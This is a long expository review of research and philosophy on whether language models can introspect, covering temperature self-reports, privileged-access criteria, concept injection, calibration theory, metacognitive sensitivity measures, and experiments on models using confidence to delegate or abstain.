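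Temperature made a better test because nothing in people corresponds to it, so a model can't copy the answer from human self-descriptions. The user also chooses the setting for each conversation, so the model can't have memorised it. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes it took the question to be about body heat. It did better when it had to write a sentence about elephants and then judge the setting from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH.

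The temperature influenced the sentence, the model reasoned about the sentence, and that reasoning led to the report. Comșa and Shanahan don't claim that the model is usually right, but they think the method could extend to other states. For example, a model might estimate its uncertainty by answering a question several times and checking how far the answers agree, and they would count the resulting report as introspective too. So on this definition a model can introspect just by reading back its own output.

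### What an outside reader could do as well

Suppose an experimenter takes your temperature while you are asleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up. You say, correctly, that you have a fever. Your internal state caused the reading and the reading caused your report, so the lightweight definition counts this as introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) use this case against Comșa and Shanahan in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. The objection is persuasive because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

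Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection if it yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process can still make mistakes. They accept that this definition leaves out some of what philosophers have meant by the word. Their interest is in the practical question of when asking a model about itself would be better than examining it from outside. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) frames the question in the same way and describes the evidence that models have such privileged access to their own states as mixed.

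In their first experiment, Song and colleagues tested whether models' reports of their own temperature follow the actual setting. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), then judged whether their temperature was HIGH or LOW. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence. The researchers ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1. All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one. Three of them also answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The reports depended much more on the sentence's style and topic than on the temperature.

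The second experiment tested whether models judge the temperature of their own sentences better than other models do, using sentences sampled at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. A model either judged its own sentence right after writing it, or received the prompt and the sentence separately and judged what some model's temperature had been. The model that wrote a sentence did no better than the other models, and none of them did better than chance.

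The chance-level scores weaken the comparison, because a task that nobody can do can't show who has an advantage. They also affect how we should interpret the original example. When the prompt asks for a plain sentence about elephants, strange wording is a fair sign of a high temperature, so a model that judges by style will sometimes be right. But if the prompt dictates the style, the same model will be wrong about half the time.

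A model could in principle do better than this by using the probabilities it has already computed, which an outside reader would have to guess. In the example above, "that" has an ordinary probability of 0.08 and is about six times as likely to come up at T = 1.5 as at T = 0.5, while "all" is about one and a half times as likely at the lower setting. If the software picked "that", the choice would be evidence of the higher setting, and such evidence adds up over a whole sentence. A request for a crazy sentence wouldn't mislead this method, since the model would already assign higher probabilities to odd words. The models that Song and colleagues tested evidently judged by style instead.

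The definition awkwardly makes introspection depend partly on what a model's observers can do. If researchers invented an instrument that could read some internal state using very few resources, a model that had been reporting this state would no longer count as introspecting, although nothing about the model had changed.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026) avoid this by specifying what the outsider can see. They say a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if an observer who knows only the input and output texts can't reliably recover it, but the model can, because its internal states encode it. They applied this standard to control as well as to reporting. Models had to write the same sentence on every turn while raising a score that depended on their internal activity, so an observer couldn't tell from the text what the score measured. The four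 models showed only small and inconsistent control. The elephant report doesn't meet this standard, because the model judged its setting from words that the observer could also read.

Philosophers distinguish privileged access from peculiar access, but these definitions combine the two. Alex Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle (2011), *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, says that we have privileged access to our mental states if our beliefs about them are more likely to amount to knowledge than our beliefs about other people's. We have peculiar access if we learn about them in a way that we can't use for anybody else's. Neither implies the other. Language model researchers often use "privileged access" to mean something closer to Byrne's peculiar access, but Song and colleagues' definition also requires greater reliability.

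### What has to happen inside the model

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tests models by concept injection, which means adding the activation pattern of a known concept to a running model and asking whether the model notices. To say what would count as success, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions on a model's description of its own state:

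1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: this influence runs inside the network, and doesn't pass through text that the model has already produced.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model has registered the fact about its state by the time it reports it, so that the report isn't where this knowledge first appears.

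A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is accurate, but the description isn't grounded if the model gives it only because developers trained it to. The fourth condition rules out a subtler case. Suppose researchers stimulate the neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and continue with "love" because the stimulation made that word more likely. The description is true, the state caused it, and the model couldn't have inferred it from earlier output, but the model recognised nothing about itself before producing the word.

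The temperature report is accurate and grounded, but it fails the internality condition. No temperature report could meet this condition, because the setting affects the network only through sampled words. Lindsey admits that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

Lindsey also discusses Felix Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection as the ability to access facts about oneself that can't be derived from training data alone. The temperature report easily meets this definition, since no training data contains the setting for the current conversation. Lindsey thinks the definition is too weak, because a model could meet it by reading its own output. He would also prefer to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states, and to say that a model has self-knowledge or a self-model if it knows how it would respond to a situation.

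Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states beyond what the input provides, which is their version of privileged access. The second condition is very demanding. The report must come from second-order computation, in which the system represents something about its own task-related representations, for example that an answer was a guess. They argue that privileged access is not enough, because a model that classifies a film review as positive also reads the answer off its hidden states, as a network does in every task, and nobody thinks it is introspecting on them.

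Singh and colleagues compare second-order computation with reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. It could detect interventions reliably, through a direct internal cause, without monitoring its state as such. A real self-monitor could print exactly the same reports, so we can't distinguish the two by their accuracy. Singh and colleagues want experiments in which the two would behave differently, together with evidence about how the network is organised. They conclude that existing experiments, including Lindsey's, don't settle whether the network is monitoring itself.

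How convincing this is depends on one's view of simple signals. Someone who thinks a signal can count as monitoring without being a metarepresentation might say the threshold rule is a crude monitor too.

The temperature report fails both conditions. It would fail the second even if the model had a private way of detecting its temperature, because temperature doesn't represent anything, so a judgement about it isn't second-order in the strict sense. A model that knows its temperature is more like a person who knows how fast they are talking than one who knows what they believe. Comșa and Shanahan wrote "internal states" instead of "mental states" to avoid implying consciousness, but this means their definition also covers settings like temperature.

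### Whose state is it?

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that even a reliable causal link between a model's states and its reports would not be enough for introspection. Introspection gives a subject knowledge of itself, so there has to be a subject that has both the state and the judgement about it.

Zakharova thinks introspection takes time and therefore needs a subject that persists. She draws on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that each step in a chatbot conversation is a separate processing event, and that different steps may run in different data centres. The user seems to be talking to one continuous partner because the software adds the conversation so far to every new prompt. Even Derek Parfit, who thought there was no self beyond a series of connected mental states, required the right kind of causal connections between them, such as memories and lasting beliefs.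 In Zakharova's view, a stored transcript isn't a connection of this kind. She compares a model's self-reports to a fictional character's diary, which can be full of convincing self-examination even though the character doesn't exist.

Comșa and Shanahan kept each of their tests within a single response because of a related worry. Any model can take over another model's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier replies itself.

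This requirement seems the least secure of those discussed here. People with profound amnesia can't remember today's experiences tomorrow, but they can still say that they are hungry. Zakharova could reply that they keep their old beliefs and desires. But a model also keeps its weights, and it isn't obvious why those shouldn't count. Within a single response, a transformer carries forward internal activity as well as words. Zakharova accepts that some readers will think a subject could introspect even if it existed only for a moment, and she has a separate argument for them.

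That argument concerns people's apparent immunity to what philosophers call error through misidentification. You may be wrong that what you feel is hunger, but if you feel it in the usual way, you can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is you or somebody else. Sydney Shoemaker explained this immunity by saying that being in a mental state directly produces the belief that one is in it, so one never has to identify oneself. Gareth Evans attributed it to the kind of information involved. When you sense from the inside that an arm is moving, the information could only be about your own arm.

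A temperature report lacks this immunity. Zakharova imagines a person who writes a paragraph about elephants, rereads it, and concludes from its muddled style that they were anxious. This may be true, and anxiety may have caused the muddle, but the person would have drawn the same conclusion from a stranger's paragraph. A model could reason about another model's sentence in the same way. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than other models' text, and the second experiment by Song and colleagues comes close to this.

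If the information reached the report by an internal route, part of this problem would disappear, since a signal that never leaves the network can only carry information about that network. The model could still attribute the state to the wrong character, because it tracks the user's state of mind as well as the assistant's. Lindsey considers it an open question whether models tie their internal states to the assistant specifically.

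Zakharova also criticises a definition from François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who say that a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. She describes a house whose thermostats monitor each room, adjust the heating together and send reports to the owner's phone. The house monitors and regulates itself, but it doesn't introspect. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that a thermostat's states aren't mental. Zakharova replies that the process could still be identical in both cases, so their definition doesn't explain what is special about introspection.

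Kammerer and Frankish don't count it as introspection when a scientist forms beliefs about her own mind by applying a theory to her behaviour or her brain scans. The elephant report looks very much like this, since the model applies information about temperature to a sentence it wrote. So although Comșa and Shanahan present their proposal as being in line with Kammerer and Frankish's, the report seems not to count as introspection under the latter.

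### Do people meet these standards?

Most of these criteria contrast introspection with inferring one's own state from evidence. Carruthers thinks that people mostly infer it. A review of his book *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him saying that our abilities for self-knowledge result "merely from turning our mindreading capacities on ourselves". The reviewer calls him the heir of Gilbert Ryle, who held that John Doe learns about himself in the same ways he learns about Richard Roe. To Ryle, the main difference was that we have more evidence about some people than about others.

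If Carruthers is right, a model that infers its temperature from its own sentence is doing roughly what people do when they work out why they are in a bad mood. He requires a metarepresentation, as he did for monkeys, but not a private route to it. He would instead object that temperature isn't a mental state. He could presumably grant self-knowledge to a model that reread its own hedges and concluded that it was unsure, as long as it had the concept of being unsure.

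Proust disagrees with him about metarepresentation. *How does metacognition work?* (The Brains Blog, 2016) gives three possible explanations of how someone can tell that she knows a name she can't yet retrieve: she has direct access to the content of her memory, she infers the content, or she has no access to it and relies on unconscious cues that predict whether she will succeed. The post defends the third. Proust (2019) argues similarly that creatures can pursue informational goals, such as remembering something or finding something out, and monitor their progress reliably without representing their mental states as mental states. She calls this procedural metacognition. The creature evaluates its own mental action.

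This differs from what Proust calls concept-based monitoring, in which people predict their success from beliefs about their abilities, as when someone who considers himself bad with names expects to forget a new one. The temperature report isn't procedural metacognition, because the model isn't judging how well its writing is going. A model that detected its sentence going wrong and started again without comment would be closer to what Proust means by the term.

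### Learning what you believe by looking at the world

Evans described a way of knowing one's own beliefs without using an inner sense or interpreting one's behaviour. *Eyes Directed Outwards*, by Conlan, Merlo and Wright, quotes his example of being asked, "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" To answer, he attends to the same things in the world as he would if someone asked him whether there will be a third world war.

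Byrne turned this into a rule, given in the Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) as "If p, believe that you believe that p". Byrne points out that the rule almost guarantees a true conclusion, even if p is false, because you have to believe p to reason from it. Someone who trusts a fortune-teller and expects to meet a beautiful stranger knows that they expect it. The rule works even though the fact that a war is coming, for example, is no evidence that you believe it is. It also explains peculiar access, since you would often be wrong if you inferred from p that your friend André believes p.

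The models in the temperature experiments seem to have followed a different rule: if the sentence is wild, believe that your temperature is high. Following this rule does not make its conclusion true, and the rule gives the wrong answer when a model at low temperature is asked for a crazy sentence.

Byrne's rule is easy for a passive learner to follow. If a model can answer whether Paris is the capital of France, it only has to put "I believe that" in front of the answer. It needs no special mechanism for looking inward and no experience of acting. One difficulty is that a base model's "I believe" would express the author's belief rather than its own.

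Another difficulty is that the rule applies only to things you believe. When a model has no belief about the year of a medieval battle, it has no p to start from. To say "I don't know", it has to detect that it has no answer, which is a fact about the model rather than the battle.

*Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* argues that looking at the world doesn't explain privileged access to our beliefs. One problem, which Byrne credits to Nishi Shah and David Velleman, is that you shouldn't start a new investigation to find out what you believe now, because it might change your mind. Byrne replies that his rule is for someone who already takes p to be true. The problem may be serious for models that reason at length before they answer, because the reasoning could create the belief they then report.

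Richard Moran, by contrast, thinks that in the central cases people know what they believe by making up their minds. On his view, a person who asks herself what she believes is settling a question, and she knows the answer because it is up to her. Byrne objects that there is often nothing left to settle. For example, he knows that he believes Barack Obama was born in Hawaii because he remembers that Obama was born there. Matthew Boyle defends Moran by arguing that anyone who can understand speech, including the question "Do I believe that p?", can know their beliefs by making up their mind. If Boyle is right, whether language models can have this kind of self-knowledge depends on whether they understand language in the full sense.

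### Where action enters the definitions

Moran and Proust both define self-knowledge or metacognition partly in terms of action, but they mean mental actions, such as settling a question or searching one's memory. Kammerer and Frankish require that the system can use information about itself to control its behaviour. Nelson and Narens also include control in their account of metacognition. The other definitions don't mention action.

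None of these definitions requires a system to get feedback from its own actions. Proust comes closest, but she cites past success and failure to explain how metacognitive feelings become reliable, and a different history might make them reliable too.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues also treat monitoring and learning from feedback separately. They derive fourteen indicators, or possible signs, of consciousness in AI from scientific theories of consciousness. One indicator is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. It comes from higher-order theories, which say that a mental state is conscious if the system represents it in the right way. Another is agency, which they describe as learning from feedback and selecting outputs to pursue goals. A system could have one of these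 without the other. A further indicator requires a system to select actions using its beliefs and to tend to revise those beliefs when its monitoring suggests that it should. This connects monitoring with action but doesn't specify how the monitoring developed.

### The verdicts compared

| View | What it requires | Verdict on the temperature report | Is action part of the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
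| Comșa and Shanahan | An accurate report caused by the state it describes | Passes | No |
| Binder and colleagues | Access to facts about oneself that training data alone can't supply | Passes | No |
| Kammerer and Frankish | Representing current mental states in a form usable for control | Fails: the model applies a theory to its own behaviour | Yes, as control of behaviour |
| Song and colleagues | More reliable information than an outsider could get at the same cost | Fails in their tests | No |
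| Aoki and colleagues | Information that the model can use but a reader of its texts can't recover | Fails: the model relied on the text | No |
| Lindsey | Accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation | Fails internality, and any temperature report would | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access and second-order computation | Fails both | No |
| Zakharova | A persisting subject and immunity to error through misidentification | Fails both | No |
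| Carruthers | A metarepresentation, which people usually reach by interpreting themselves | Fails: temperature isn't a mental state, but the method is acceptable | No |
| Proust | Evaluating one's own mental actions | Fails: the model evaluates nothing | Yes, mental action |
| Byrne | Moving from a fact about the world to a belief about one's belief | Doesn't apply: temperature isn't a belief | No |
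| Moran | Making up one's mind | Doesn't apply: the model can't settle its temperature by deliberating | Yes, mental action |
| Butlin, Long and colleagues | Telling reliable perceptual representations from noise | Fails | Only in other indicators |

Some of these disagreements are mostly about words. Comșa and Shanahan could agree with Lindsey on every fact about the elephant sentence, including that the model inferred its temperature from its own output, and disagree only about whether to call this introspection.

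Carruthers and those who demand privileged access disagree about how people know themselves, as well as about definitions. If people mostly interpret themselves, a definition that excludes interpretation also excludes most of what we call introspection in humans. Singh and colleagues recognize this, and say their criticism applies only to claims that models can inspect their own hidden states. They grant that interpretive self-knowledge is easier to have.

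Proust's view also conflicts with that of Singh and colleagues. Suppose a cue inside a system predicts failure and makes the system stop and try again. Proust may count this as real metacognition even if the system has no concept of its own states, while Singh and colleagues may consider it no better than a rule that prints a message when the activations get too large.

Song and colleagues' definition of introspection can include reports that Lindsey's excludes, and vice versa, though they seem to want the same thing. A model that worked out its temperature from its own word probabilities would do better than an outsider who didn't have those probabilities, so it could satisfy Song and colleagues. It would fail Lindsey's internality condition, because it would be relying on which words the software had picked. A model might also have a faint internal signal of its own uncertainty that a researcher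 could read more accurately with a simple instrument and no more computation. A report based on this signal could meet all of Lindsey's conditions, but Song and colleagues wouldn't count it as introspection.

Byrne's rule has a similar problem. If a model finds out whether it believes a war is coming by considering whether a war is coming, anyone else can find out with no more computation by asking it the same question. So Song and colleagues would not count this method as introspection, even though it may be the main way people know their own beliefs.

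Uncertainty is a better test of these criteria than temperature. It can be a state of the network before the software picks any word, so a report of it could in principle meet even the internality condition. Uncertainty is also about the model's own answer, as a second-order judgement has to be.

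## Does accurate confidence count as metacognition?

Before treating a model's accurate confidence as metacognition, we need to know where the accuracy comes from. A model that is right 70 percent of the time when its confidence is 70 percent appears to have learned something about itself. But next-token training should produce accurate probabilities anyway, and somebody who has never examined the model may be able to predict its mistakes just as well.

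### Why prediction produces calibrated probabilities

Suppose a certain word comes next with frequency q in texts of some kind, and a model gives it probability p. To keep things simple, treat all other words as a single alternative. The model's loss is −log p when the word occurs and −log(1 − p) when it doesn't, so the expected loss is

L(p) = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

and its slope is

dL/dp = (p − q) / [p(1 − p)]

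The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is lowest at p = q. If q is 0.7, the expected loss is about 0.61 at p = 0.7, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. Training that reduces the loss therefore pushes the model towards calibration, meaning that its confidence matches the actual frequencies.

The model can become calibrated without acting, because its prediction can't change q. A weather forecaster can become calibrated in the same way, even though her forecasts don't affect the rain. She also doesn't need a concept of herself, because her probabilities are about the weather.

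### From the next word to one's own answer

The probability that a writer will use a word can differ from the probability that the word is correct. Suppose 80 percent of writers who complete the sentence "People use only ... percent of their brains" write "ten". A calibrated predictor of what people write gives "ten" a probability of 0.8, but if it offers "ten" as its own answer, it is wrong every time.

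The two probabilities match when the writers are reliable, as in a quiz book with an answer key. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) present a theory of why base models are calibrated, but accept that it doesn't apply to tests built from common misconceptions.

They also distinguished a model's confidence in a meaning from its confidence in particular words. A model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so no single next-word probability gives its confidence in Paris. Instead, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the confidence was 70 percent. The model was calibrated at that level if the largest group was right on about 70 percent of the questions where its confidence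 was 70 percent.

In more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. The tests used mathematics problems, trivia and difficult factual questions.

A model that is 70 percent confident on questions it gets right only 60 percent of the time could reduce its loss by moving some probability away from its top answer on those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume, with some theoretical support, that training finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn.

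This adjustment has an interesting requirement. To make it from the first word of an answer, the network must already carry information about how likely it is to end up with a Paris-type answer, before it has settled on the wording. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how a model's own answers would be distributed. The models for which this was easy were also better calibrated. Calibration in mathematics broke down when models reasoned step by step, as the theory suggests, since a model usually can't foresee where a long calculation will end. (Some kinds of post-training can also spoil calibration.)

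Passive training can therefore give a network information about its own upcoming answers, which is closer to self-monitoring than predicting somebody else's next word. But the forecast might just be the answer beginning to form. The researchers computed the confidence by sampling each model 50 times. The models neither stated this number nor used it, and in this respect they resemble Nelson and Narens's powerless spy.

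### How to measure the accuracy of confidence

Calibration is only one way for confidence to be accurate. Two systems might each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. System A reports 70 percent confidence in every answer. System B reports 90 percent confidence on 60 questions and gets 54 of them right, then reports 40 percent on the other 40 and gets 16 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes.

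Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the system was more confident in the right one, with ties counting as half. Every pair is a tie for A, so its AUC is 0.5. For B there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. Confidence is higher for the right answer in 1,296 of them, equal in 708 and lower in 96, so

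AUC = (1,296 + 354) / 2,100 ≈ 0.79

A system can also be sensitive without being calibrated. Suppose System C reports 99 percent confidence whenever it is right and 98 percent whenever it is wrong. Its AUC is 1, but its confidence in its wrong answers is far too high. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that poor calibration leads a user to misread the confidence score, whereas a score with no sensitivity is uninformative. A user who learned what C's two scores mean could find all its errors, which would be impossible with A.

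Sensitivity matters in practice because it determines how much accuracy a system gains by declining questions. If each system answered only the half of its questions on which it was most confident, B would be right about 90 percent of the time and A still only 70 percent. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) reports the same pattern in real models. Models whose confidence was more informative about their correctness gained more accuracy by abstaining (a rank correlation of 0.80), although their final accuracy depended mostly on their initial accuracy.

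Prediction training also rewards sensitivity. Under the loss above, A's confidence has an average loss of 0.61 and B's has an average loss of 0.46. So a learner reduces its loss by using any information that separates its likely successes from its likely failures.

One problem with the AUC is that it depends on ability at the task itself. Psychologists deal with this using signal detection theory, which treats a judgement as a decision based on noisy evidence. When someone sorts statements into true and false, their d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the evidence that true and false statements typically produce, measured in units of the noise. Someone with a higher d′ makes fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those mistakes are on borderline cases, where confidence is low. Their confidence therefore separates right answers from wrong ones better, even if they are no better at monitoring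 themselves.

Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the decision and nothing else, would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as the observed ones. Meta-d′ has the same units as d′, so we can divide it by d′. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings lost none of the evidence behind the decision, and a ratio of 0.5 means that they were only as informative as those of an ideal observer with half the d′. The ratio can exceed 1 if more information arrives after the decision but before the rating, for example when someone notices a mistake just after answering. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) adds that meta-d′ corrects for a general bias towards high or low ratings.

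Researchers have begun to apply these measures to language models, and the results vary by task, subject, model and how they measure the model's confidence. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the percentage a model states and the probability calculated from its tokens measure different things, and the stated percentages are mostly too high.

### What an outsider could predict

None of these measures shows where the confidence came from. Suppose a teacher who has never encountered System B reads its 100 questions. She judges 60 of them easy and 40 hard, and knows from experience that similar systems answer about 90 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones correctly. If her sorting matches B's, her confidence in B's answers will be exactly as calibrated and sensitive as B's. She would be using what Hampton called a public mechanism, and B might be using the same one.

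In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model has any advantage over such an outsider. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which questions each of the two would get right on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. When shown only the question, Llama predicted whether its own answer would be right with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted the same for Llama with 78.2 percent. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen did better for both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers, which evidently helped more than being the model that had answered.

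Experience with other systems also helped. A small model trained on the records of eight models predicted the correctness of Llama3.1-8B's and Gemma3-27B's answers better than predictors trained only on each model's own record. These predictors seem to have learned something like the teacher's general sense of what such systems find difficult.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide a real advantage. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity as it read a question, to predict whether it would answer correctly. They then tried to make the same predictions from another model's activity. Across all the questions, the model's own activity gave little or no advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones, so a sign that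 one model would fail was usually a sign that the other would too.

They therefore looked separately at the questions that only one of the two models got right. On factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its correctness about 5 percent better, and this held in all nine comparisons. In mathematics there was still no advantage. A likely reason is that models differ in which obscure facts they have stored, while the difficulty of a long calculation is apparent from the question itself.

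This is decent evidence that networks contain a small amount of private information about their own knowledge. The researchers extracted that information with a probe, which doesn't show whether the networks themselves use it.

Other researchers try to control for difficulty statistically. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.88 for a model's confidence in its medical judgements. Confidence was still higher on right answers after adjustment for the strength of the evidence in each case, the quality of the information and the form of the prompt. But such an adjustment accounts only for the sources of difficulty that were measured. The model lowered its confidence appropriately when information was missing, but not when the evidence conflicted.

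Comparing two answers to the same question is a cleaner method because it holds the question's difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with a model that passes its text through the same layers repeatedly. Before the model stated an answer, a probe on its internal activity predicted whether that answer would be right. The probe's AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a simple classifier that read only the visible words. Across different questions, however, the probe had no clear advantage over a language model trained to read those words. Between two answers to the same question, the internal activity still carried some signal about which was right, and the question's difficulty could not explain that signal.

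### What models learn from their own results

If a model's stated confidence is poor, developers can train it to predict its own accuracy. *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what ten models, two of them base models, learned from this training. Before answering each multiple-choice question in science, medicine or arithmetic, the models had to predict whether they would get it right. The researchers kept some topics out of the training set for testing.

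Before training, the models' stated percentages were almost uncorrelated with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Some of this difference may come from the change in method, since the later predictions came from a probe on the network's final layer instead of stated percentages.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with two properties of each model's answers. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency was how concentrated its probabilities were, whether or not they were concentrated on the right option:

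consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and M is the number of options. A model that gives each of four years for a battle a probability of 0.25 has a consistency of 0. If it gives one year 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is about 0.88. But if the favoured year is wrong, its accuracy is only 0.01.

On unfamiliar topics, the trained predictions mostly followed consistency. For one model tested on medicine, they correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The clearest failures came when the model predicted success on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, the predictions followed accuracy almost perfectly (0.99), but the test questions were multiplications by a single digit, and the training questions included harder multiplications and equally easy sums. On science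 and medicine questions, the predictions of the models trained on arithmetic followed consistency again. In general, the further a question was from the training data, the more the predictions reflected consistency.

Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to first-person metacognition, in which the model reads a property of its own state. They compare tracking accuracy to third-person metacognition, in which the model learns from its record which topics it is good at, as an observer could. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it could still track consistency but largely lost the ability to track accuracy. So the models weren't simply copying their consistency from the output probabilities at the end of the network.

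The "first-person" label needs some care. Anyone can measure a model's consistency by asking it the same question many times, and Yax and colleagues didn't test whether another model could predict it. The training also left the adapted networks unable to answer questions, so strictly speaking, a modified copy was predicting the original's answers.

The result is still relevant to what passive learners can do. The training target was the model's own accuracy, so this was action feedback. But what the models learned specifically about their successes and failures stayed close to the topics they had trained on. The signal that carried over to new topics was how concentrated their answers were. That signal existed before this training, though feedback may have taught the models to use it as a guide to accuracy.

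The consistency of a model's answers also can't reveal that a claim is false if the model has learned it as firmly as a true one. Feedback on other topics doesn't remove this limit. Smith's monkey had a similar problem with his misplaced boundary between sparse and dense boxes.

### Using confidence without reporting it

Since metacognition involves control as well as monitoring, it matters whether models act on their confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, designed two games to test this without asking for any self-reports. (This is Christopher Ackerman, not the Ackerman who compared puzzle-solving across cultures.)

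In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well an imaginary teammate has done on earlier questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, trying to maximise the team's score. Delegating plays much the same role as the dolphin's third paddle. Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could check whether they delegated the ones they tended to get wrong.

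He tried to rule out the teacher's method by controlling for each question's subject, length and, where available, human ratings of difficulty. For some models he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many of the models, released in 2024 and 2025, were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong. The effect was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. Newer and more capable models generally did better.

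Correctness is a crude measure of a model's uncertainty, since a model can be confidently wrong. When Ackerman instead measured uncertainty by the spread of the model's answer probabilities, the correlation rose to nearly 0.5 for the best model. This fits the finding that models track their consistency better than their accuracy.

The models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those questions. Some rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team score higher than either member would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

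As in the animal experiments, the option to decline might simply compete with the answers. Ackerman ran a version in which the model only chose whether to answer or delegate, without giving an answer, and models could still succeed. This result makes direct competition a less likely explanation, although a weak candidate answer could still influence the choice.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model is shown a question it answered earlier, but not the answer it gave. It is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. To succeed, it must work out what it would have answered and avoid it.

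Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". If g is how often the model changes its answer in the game and n is how often it does so in the neutral version, the score is

(g − n) / (1 − n)

A model that changed 20 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 60 percent in the game would score 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5, and most scored lower.

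Ackerman checked whether the models could have done well by guessing at random, picking an implausible option or adding noise to their choices. None of these strategies explained the success of three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini) on either set of questions. For instance, when these models changed their answer, they chose what had been their second most probable option more often than chance would predict.

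Another explanation is that a model told that an answer was wrong might infer that the answer was the most tempting wrong option, and avoid that option. A person could do the same for a stranger's exam paper. Ackerman's tests don't exclude this, because avoiding the tempting option would also lead the model to its second choice. He also found that the models changed their answers more often when they had originally been uncertain. This makes self-simulation look less likely, because a system that could simulate itself should find its confident answers the easiest to predict and avoid.

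*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger link between confidence and action. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then saw them again with the option to abstain. An increase of 0.1 in its original confidence, calculated from its answer probabilities, lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Once confidence was taken into account, the difficulty of the question did little more to predict whether the model would abstain.

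They also intervened in another model, Gemma 3 27B. They found a direction in its internal activity that distinguished confident trials from unconfident ones, and pushed the activity both ways along it. The model abstained 66.5 percent of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7 percent of the time under the strongest push towards high confidence.

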